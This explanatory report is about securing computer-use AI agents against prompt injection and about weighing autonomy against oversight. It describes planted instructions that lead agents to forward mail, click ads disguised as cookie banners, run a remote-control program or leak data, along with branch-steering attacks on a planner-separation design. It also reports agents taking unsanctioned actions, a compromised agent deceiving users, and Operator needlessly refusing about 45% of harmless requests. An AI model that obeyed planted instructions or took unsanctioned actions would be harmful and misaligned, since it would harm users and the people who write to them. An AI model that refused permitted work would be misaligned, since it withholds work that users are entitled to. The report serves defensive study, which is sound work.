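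Data from real use partly supports the result. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though this doesn't prove they are careless, since most of the prompts are probably harmless. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, people who choose manual approval may do different work.

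Approval prompts are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and files, found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a command to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. A request to click at a certain screen position would be at least as hard to judge.

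Confirmation can work much better when requests are few and easy to understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. In the initial sample of 94, those who decided on each action as it came up blocked 25 percentage points more overreach than those who wrote four rules in advance. They approved only about 40% of a comparable set of actions. The group that wrote rules had 16 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

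Developers can therefore limit how often an agent asks the user for approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends recording low-risk steps for later review, asking before high-impact ones, and preferring actions that the user can reverse, such as saving a draft instead of sending it. In the email example, the user would see few routine requests alongside the unexpected request to forward messages.

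### Required supervision on sensitive sites

On certain websites, including email services, Operator had a watch mode that paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. A user who saw the agent search for "confidential" would have had a chance to stop it. But a user who has to watch the whole time might save little effort over writing the replies themselves. A developer also has to decide in advance which sites are sensitive, and can't make the user pay attention.

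*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested supervision with 22 people and 16 imitation websites. Each site contained a dark pattern, a design that manipulates visitors, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Participants did half the tasks themselves and watched recordings of the agent Operator doing the other half. Supervising Operator led to better results than working alone on 10 tasks and worse results on 2. But people noticed less of the manipulation when they supervised, because they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen.

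When the researchers tested Operator alone, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and paused to ask the user in the other 5. With a person supervising, 91–100% of runs avoided the manipulation in those 11 tasks, depending on the task, but only 25–82% did in the 5 where Operator had paused. Each rate comes from about 11 people, so the individual rates are imprecise.

Better displays may not stop people from missing an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of a computer-use agent, in which people missed small but important errors. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and feel more confident, but barely improved their accuracy.

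People may not realise they have missed something. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), participants watched agents under six kinds of attack and were just as willing to delegate tasks afterwards. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe having paid less attention to an agent but might not notice it at the time.

### Refusal of whole classes of task

A developer can train the agent to refuse an entire class of task, such as bank transfers, no matter who asks. This is the main safeguard against malicious users, because they will approve every confirmation and ignore every warning. OpenAI found that Operator refused 97% of requests for illicit activities. In September 2025, Anthropic similarly limited Claude's ability to create accounts or post on social media.

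Refusals don't prevent harmful actions outside the banned classes. Operator would have needed to be able to send email, so a ban on banking wouldn't have stopped it from following the vendor's instruction. The model may also fail to recognise a disguised task as banned and carry it out.

OpenAI made Operator especially cautious, which made it less useful. On a test of needless refusals, it wrongly refused about 45% of the harmless requests, compared with about 10% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI developed the test for ChatGPT, and its requests probably sounded more suspicious than everyday ones, so ordinary users would have met fewer refusals.

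In return, Operator did better on a difficult set of harmful requests, scoring 92% against GPT-4o's 80%. Both models scored 100% on the standard set, so the extra caution made no difference there. Newer models seem to handle this trade-off better, since Claude Opus 5 completed nearly all of the legitimate but sensitive requests in Anthropic's coding test.

### Separating the plan from the screen

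The monitors, classifiers and training described above can reduce the chance that a planted instruction works, but none guarantees it will fail. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to provide that guarantee by keeping the model that makes decisions away from anything an attacker can write.

Separating planning from reading untrusted content has already worked for agents with programmers' tools. One model, the planner, receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan. A second model reads emails and web pages but can't change the plan. This separation is much harder for a computer-use agent, which normally takes a screenshot before every step to decide what to do next. Giving the planner those screenshots exposes it to any text an attacker has put on the screen, but without them it can't check whether a page has loaded or where a button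 is.

Foerster and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that screens are fairly predictable. Their system works in four stages:

1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a program with branches for the situations it expects, such as a browser that is already open or a banner asking about cookies.
2. The program asks the second model about the current screen, for example where the search box is.
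3. A further check compares the answer with what the plan expected and returns only true or false.
4. The program follows the branch for that result, then carries out the action the planner wrote there.

The plans are long, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for agents with programmers' tools on the AgentDojo benchmark. About half of each plan was alternatives the agent never needed.

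#### What the design guarantees

The researchers guarantee what they call control flow integrity, meaning that only the planner decides which actions go into the program, in what order and under what conditions. In the email example, the plan for drafting replies has no step that forwards mail, and the hidden instruction can't add one.

An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. In what the researchers call branch steering, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The plan already includes closing such banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking another model for a second opinion, but versions of their attacks got past both defences. They assumed that the attacker knows the task and can roughly predict the plan. This assumption favours the attacker, but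 closing cookie banners is an easy step to predict.

Attackers can also corrupt the details of a legitimate action. If the user asked the agent to forward a document, a false answer about what is on the screen might lead the agent to send it to the wrong person. When an agent uses programmers' tools, a rule can restrict who receives an email. Such rules are hard to write for clicks, because the same position might be "log in" on one screen and "delete" on another.

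#### How much ability it keeps

Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. They tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 OSWorld tasks, which, judging by the paper's counts, were the ones the unprotected agent had solved. The protected version solved 62 (57%) within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first.

The first-attempt figure is closer to what a user would experience. Five attempts help only if something can pick out the successful one, and a failed attempt may already have sent an email or deleted a file. The unprotected agent also had only 15 steps per task, so the 109 tasks were probably among the easier ones.

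The design reduced performance less for a weaker agent. On its own, UI-TARS, a small open model, scored 24.4% on the full benchmark. With the design and a strong planner, it scored 29.0% when allowed three attempts, but would have scored about 22% on the first attempt. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the unprotected agent.

The loss may shrink as planners improve. On one set of 60 tasks, replacing the model that reads the screen changed the result over five attempts by only about three points, so performance depended mostly on the planner. But some jobs don't suit a fixed plan. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the planner can't write the steps without reading the email.

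A plan written in advance also gives the user something to check. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. They may reject many plans because they want a different approach, not because they see a danger. Approving an ordinary agent's plan also gives limited protection, because a planted instruction can change what the agent does afterwards. Foerster and colleagues' design prevents the attacker from adding steps to the approved plan.

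### Safeguards in current products

The products of late 2026 still combine several of Operator's safeguards, but some now ask the user less often. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that, the following week, auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their business runs on.

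Google's Gemini for Mac relies more on limits and confirmation. Users select which apps it can use, and it pauses for logins and payments. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, lets developers choose between a request for approval and a full handover, in which a person can change the details of an action before it runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which describes Amazon's approach, notes that Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

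These choices are hard for outsiders to compare. Anthropic publishes attack success rates with its safeguards on and off, but its 0.4% rate of needless blocks comes from its internal use of Claude Code. A buyer can't assume the same rate for an agent that does office work through a screen.

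## How is the risk weighed against the benefits of letting agents act alone?

An agent that acts alone can save its user much more work than one that asks before every click, but it can also do harm before anyone notices. Whether that risk is worth taking depends partly on how much work agents save, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 are mixed.

### Time and money saved

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed dozens of agent configurations on identical virtual machines. On 50 short OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 90.8% and averaged 90 seconds per task. A person typically needs about two minutes, so the agent saves much time only if the user can do something else while it works, which they can't if it keeps asking for permission.

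The possible savings are larger on long tasks. On 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, Astra at high effort scored 75.0%, took about 15 minutes per task and cost $7.39 per task. The median task in the full benchmark takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. But the 75.0% includes credit for partly finished tasks, and the best agents of late 2026 seem to finish only a third to a half of these tasks, so someone still has to find and fix what went wrong.

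Suppose an agent completes 40% of such jobs, and its user spends 20 minutes checking each one and redoes the failures from scratch. The average job then takes about 78 minutes of the user's time (20 + 0.6 × 96), compared with 96 without the agent. The user would save more time if they could repair the failures instead of starting again. Skipping the check would save even more, but only until an error or an attack got through.

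Results on live websites are less encouraging. In *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several websites, Perplexity's Comet fully completed 6.0% of tasks, although it earned 48.0% in partial credit. An agent's speed is also a poor measure of the time it saves. People took an average of 16.3 minutes per task, while two other commercial agents, Genspark and Dia, took less than two minutes but were near the bottom for partial credit.

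Some jobs may not need a computer-use agent. In *EverydayBench* (2026), OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 25 everyday online tasks twice, once with computer use and once with web search only. It passed 32.0% both times, and its average scores were almost the same (78.4 and 77.4). Twenty-five tasks are too few to rule out a real difference, and a search tool can't submit a form. But where search does equally well, letting the agent control the computer and use the user's logins adds risk for no measured benefit.

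The clearest measurement of time saved comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), which compared administrators who used a purpose-built AI agent with others who worked without it. At equal accuracy, the group with the agent needed 43% less time across four tasks. On one of them, adding users, accuracy also rose from 49% to 76%. The trial is good evidence that AI can speed up office work, but it is weak evidence about computer-use agents because this agent didn't operate a screen.

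### Access for people who can't easily use a computer

An agent may be far more valuable to people who find ordinary software hard to use. For example, most programs are designed for users who can see a layout and point at things, but blind people usually work with a screen reader, which reads the contents of the screen aloud in sequence.

For *Are We There Yet?* (2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues gave eight blind people a computer-use agent with an interface that worked with their screen readers. Over three weeks, the participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of them and partly completed another 34%. It was best at direct requests, such as changing a font or inserting a table, and worse when it had to find a hidden control or keep track of several requirements.

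In one case, the agent wrongly told the user that Microsoft Word had no option for custom margins. A sighted user could check this by looking through the menu, but checking with a screen reader takes longer. The same problem affects security, because a suspicious pop-up is harder to notice for a user who can't see it. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer agents would probably complete more of the commands, but a higher success rate wouldn't make their mistakes easier to check.

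Not all the participants wanted the agent to have more autonomy. They often wanted it to describe the screen, explain the options or help when they got stuck, while they did the rest. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Some kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, so the 52.5% covers only the tasks they were willing to hand over. The study had only eight participants, so it can't show how common these views are, but it suggests that developers could provide much of the benefit of access without letting the agent act alone on the riskiest tasks.

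### What is lost when the agent has to ask

Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task in *OSWorld 2.0*. If a user spent five seconds approving each one, the approvals alone would take about 26 minutes. That is less than the 1.6 hours the task would take by hand, but the user would have to stay at the screen the whole time.

Many people respond to permission prompts by approving everything. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, people let agents act without asking because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people who used AI agents, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read the prompts carefully. Yet 14 of the 16 would use a fully automatic mode only for low-stakes tasks.

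A user could give the agent standing rules, such as allowing it to read files but never spend money. In the full sample of 113 people in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, such rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But they didn't reliably save time after including setup time, and they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action.

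This was mostly because people avoided deciding in advance. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later. Users then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group. The agent itself started these actions, so the study doesn't measure how well people would catch an attacker's requests, which would presumably be harder to spot.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that users of commercial products often must either approve actions themselves or rely on an AI reviewer over which they have little or no control.

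### A break-even rule

A simple rule can make the trade-off explicit. Let the agent act alone if

v > e × s × L

where v is the value of not having to answer a request, e is the chance that the agent meets an attack during the action, s is the chance that the attack succeeds, and L is the loss if it does. The right-hand side is the average loss from attacks that asking would have prevented.

Suppose v is $0.10, about seven seconds of work for someone who earns $50 an hour, and e is 1 in 10,000. If s is 0.5%, the two sides are equal when L is $0.10 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.005) = $200,000. If s is 30%, they are equal when L is about $3,300. Both values of s are realistic for 2026. Without safeguards, 0.54% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 in computer use succeeded, as did 29.7% of attacks on Claude Mythos 5 in the browser.

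Most people could reasonably let the more resistant agent sort their photos or fill in a form without asking, but they should want the weaker one to ask before it touches a bank account holding more than a few thousand dollars.

The result depends heavily on e, and the value used for e is a guess. Researchers have counted planted instructions on public websites, but those counts don't measure how often an agent opens the pages while it has access to something worth stealing. If e were ten times higher, the break-even losses would fall to $20,000 and about $330.

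The rule also assumes that users stop every attack they are asked about. If they stop only a share c, asking prevents an average loss of c × e × s × L. Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, so the last column of this table uses c = 0.136.

| Attack success rate | Break-even loss if users stop every attack | Break-even loss if users stop 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $200,000 | about $1.5 million |
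| 30% | about $3,300 | about $24,500 |

Autonomy looks much better in the last column only because asking an inattentive user prevents so little, not because the agent is safer. For such a user, the more important choice is whether to give the agent the task at all, which depends on how the average loss compares with everything the agent saves them. If the agent saves $20 of work and the weaker agent's figures apply, the break-even loss is about $670,000. This may help explain why people use agents they know to be imperfect.

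#### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats e as fixed, but e depends on which targets attackers choose. Few people used AI browsers in 2026, so criminals had little reason to plant instructions aimed at those browsers. If millions of people let agents make payments, attacks would pay better and e would rise. It would probably rise fastest for agents that are easy to trick, so e and s tend to be high together. A user who relies on last year's attack rate may therefore underestimate the risk of products that have become popular since then.

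Losses can also come all at once, which an average doesn't show. Suppose the weaker agent takes a million actions a year, each with a possible loss of $3,000. Letting it act without asking is worth $100,000 in total. About 100 of the actions meet an attack and 30 of those attacks succeed, which costs $90,000, so under the rule the agent should act alone. But the same average could come from nine years without an attack and one year with losses of $900,000. A small company might not survive that year, though an insurer might be able to absorb the losses.

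Third parties bear some of the loss too. If a hijacked agent causes $10,000 of damage and the user pays $2,000 of it, a user who considers only their own loss lets the agent act alone, because $2,000 is below the break-even of $3,300. Counting the full $10,000 would lead to the opposite decision. The contacts who receive a phishing message from the user's account never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the convenience.

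The rule still works reasonably well for one user's everyday tasks, where L is small and falls on that user. It works badly for a developer deciding whether to release an agent to millions of people, and it can't handle catastrophic harm, because nobody has reliable values of e or L for it.

### Two release decisions

Anthropic released computer use in October 2024 despite the risk of prompt injection, which it named in the announcement. It argued that introducing the capability later, in a model that already carried much more serious risks, would be more dangerous, and that it was better to start on the safety problems "before the stakes are too high". It also asked developers in the public beta to take precautions, and it steered Claude away from social media posts and government websites before the US elections.

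OpenAI took longer than Anthropic to release its agent, Operator. In January 2025, The Information reported that worries about prompt injection had delayed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024, later updated). OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards and said that OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same. His second point is more about OpenAI's reputation than about safety. The delay may also have been short, because Bloomberg had reported in November that OpenAI was aiming for January, and Operator came out that month.

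Events soon partly supported Zaremba's view. Within days of Anthropic's release, a security researcher got Claude to download and run a program that gave him control of the machine. OpenAI launched Operator with a monitor and other safeguards it had tested, but within weeks the same researcher got private data out of it. The delay produced a better-protected agent, but a determined person could still trick it.

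OpenAI's later conduct also weakens the contrast. Outsiders tricked its Atlas browser within days of the October 2025 launch, so by then OpenAI was also selling an agent with a known weakness and fixing it after release.

The evidence for Anthropic's argument is more mixed. Claude could complete only 14.9% of OSWorld's short tasks in 2024, so the stakes were indeed low, and there is no confirmed case of serious harm from that first version. Anthropic had also built much stronger safeguards by the time its models became dangerous. With the best safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Mythos 5 in the company's 2026 browser test.

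But Anthropic expected to learn early enough to make later models safe, and the models themselves didn't become reliably resistant to attacks. Twenty months after the first release, nearly a third of browser attacks still worked on Mythos 5 without safeguards. Mythos 5 is also far more capable, and it took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's incident that summer. Anyone who uses such a model without the developer's safeguards is in the situation Anthropic hoped to avoid, where the stakes are high and the problem is still unsolved.

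It is also unclear how much of the progress required a public release. Anthropic learned from real use what people ask of an agent and which websites they visit. But many of the attacks used to improve the models came from competitions and automated attackers, which work on imitation websites and need no customers. The case for early release is therefore strongest when the agent is weak and has few users and little access. Neither company's history is good evidence of whether a wide release was wise, because attackers had shown little interest in either product.

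### Should agents be on sale if nobody can fully solve the problem?

In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams, which people have never eliminated either. The company wants users to be able to trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. It thinks it can stay ahead of attackers because it can study its own model's reasoning, knows how its defences work and has more computing power. It uses each attack it finds before they do for training, which should make attacks harder and more expensive.

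Tricking an agent is somewhat like scamming an employee, and companies still give employees email even though some fall for fraud. But a trick that fools one agent may also fool thousands of others running on the same model, whereas a trick that fools one employee may not fool the next. Agents also work faster than people and are less likely to stop because something feels wrong.

Following OpenAI's advice to users reduces the benefit of an agent as well as the risk. OpenAI recommends keeping the agent logged out where possible, checking confirmation requests carefully and avoiding broad instructions, such as telling it to review their emails and do whatever is needed. The first measure reduces L and the last probably reduces s. But a broad instruction to deal with the inbox is close to what many people want to give an autonomous agent.

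#### The National Cyber Security Centre

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more pessimistic about a technical solution. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into an ordinary field, such as a search box, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with queries that fix in advance which part is the command, so the database never runs what the visitor typed.

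A language model can't reliably separate instructions from data, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. The NCSC therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it holds the user's powers and a stranger can trick it into using them. The NCSC recommends fixed limits on what the system can do and distrusts any product that claims to stop prompt injection. It says that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

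He also describes a stricter design, in which the model's permissions drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent that opened a stranger's email might still summarise it, but it couldn't check the user's calendar for a free afternoon and accept a meeting the email proposes, because the stranger couldn't do that either. According to The Record, the proposal's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

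This position implies that an agent can reasonably compare hotel prices without supervision but perhaps shouldn't run a company's payments, even if the same model is used for both tasks. The NCSC's reasoning is persuasive as long as models mix instructions and data. It is less helpful for deciding how much risk is tolerable, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

The post also cites SQL injection as a reason for caution. These attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases but few of them had protections. Safer designs became normal only after about a decade of break-ins, and the author fears that prompt injection could follow the same course.

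#### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

The research and advisory company Gartner told businesses in December 2025 to block AI browsers until they could manage the risks. Gartner's reasons included prompt injection, stolen login details and mistaken purchases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. It also worried that employees would have the agent complete their mandatory security training. Thurrott's *Gartner* reports that the company expected merely understanding the risks to take "years, not months".

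Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) replied that a blanket ban was futile because the technology had already spread throughout companies. This objection is to the method, not to Gartner's view of the danger. If a company blocks a program on its own computers, staff may use it on their personal ones, where the employer has no control.

Thurrott pointed out that Gartner's definition of an AI browser includes Microsoft Edge, which comes with Windows. The definition has become harder to apply since then, because Google has built an agent into Chrome and other companies have put computer use into desktop apps. A company can more easily switch off the agent features, or keep them away from sensitive accounts, than block the whole program. Gartner's advice still seems sensible for a hospital or a bank when an agent combines outside content with confidential records, but it is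 harder to justify for an employee who uses an agent to compare train times.

#### Are browser agents ready for the public?

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, the University of Washington researchers who tested seven browsers, think browser agents aren't ready for the general public. They worry that the agents remove a separation between websites that people have relied on for decades without knowing it existed.

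Most of the agents in that test refused to obey planted instructions, which developers could cite in reply. But the attempts were deliberately simple, and Atlas leaked data in most runs of a fuller test that June. The Washington researchers' argument is strong against giving ordinary users an agent that is signed in everywhere by default, but weaker against agents with a separate browser and few accounts.

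#### Asking users to keep watch

When Anthropic launched a feature in September 2025 that let Claude create files and run code, it told users to monitor Claude for unexpected behaviour. Simon Willison called this "unfairly outsourcing the problem" (quoted in Underhill, 2025, *New Claude Feature Turns Into a Hacker’s Playground*). His objection to that feature applies at least as well to computer-use agents, because they may take hundreds of actions in a task.

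Later research mostly supports him. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a study in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. It adds that an action may not include the information a user needs to judge it. For instance, a request to upload a file may look harmless unless the user remembers that the agent copied customer records into that file ten minutes earlier.

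Anthropic now seems to accept much of this criticism, since it has replaced most approval requests with automatic checks. But only users know whether they meant to resign or to pay a new supplier, so agents can still reasonably ask them a few clear questions about such actions.

#### The developers' case for layers

Developers reply to most of these critics that they don't rely on any single defence. Suppose an attack has to get past the model's training, a monitor and a check on actions, and each lets 20% of attacks through. If the three fail independently, 0.8% of attacks succeed (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but if they all fail on the same attacks, 20% do.

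The truth is probably somewhere in between, because the layers often consist of similar language models, so similar text may fool more than one of them. Layers clearly helped in Anthropic's browser test, but a researcher later got through the same kind of protection in Claude Code with an attack designed for it. Users can therefore expect layers to reduce the number of successful attacks, but layers are a poor reason to give an agent access to anything the user couldn't bear to lose. Fixed limits are useful because they don't depend on a model's judgement, so they are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

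### Why OpenAI closed Atlas

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire Atlas, with a target date of 9 August. It gave product reasons for the decision, not the critics' objections. James Sun of OpenAI said that persuading people to change browsers had proved harder than adding features to the ones they already used, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. He also said that building a browser didn't play to the company's strengths.

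Security may have been an unstated reason for OpenAI's decision to shut down Atlas, but it is unlikely to have been the main one, because the ChatGPT desktop app then gained a built-in browser that can log in to accounts and download files (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). Agents can also work in a separate browser on OpenAI's servers. This may protect the files on a user's own computer, but an agent logged in to an email account can still leak the emails.

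### Who decides whether an agent is safe enough?

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. This duty covers the model and large-scale risks, and the Act sets no maximum attack success rate for computer-use agents. A developer that tests thoroughly and publishes a poor result must therefore still judge for itself whether the product is ready.

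Developers differ widely in how much they disclose about how they weigh this risk against the benefits of autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) gave Perplexity's Comet its highest autonomy rating because the agent ran without approval once a user had started it. The researchers found no published safety tests specific to Comet and no testing by outsiders, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. The company may have run private tests, but customers couldn't have taken them into account.

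After release, employers choose whether to allow an agent on their machines, and users choose what to connect it to and how often it should ask for approval. Website owners have some influence too. Amazon, for example, threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent when it visited the site. People who write to an agent's user have the least say, because they can't know whether an agent will read their messages and can't refuse permission.
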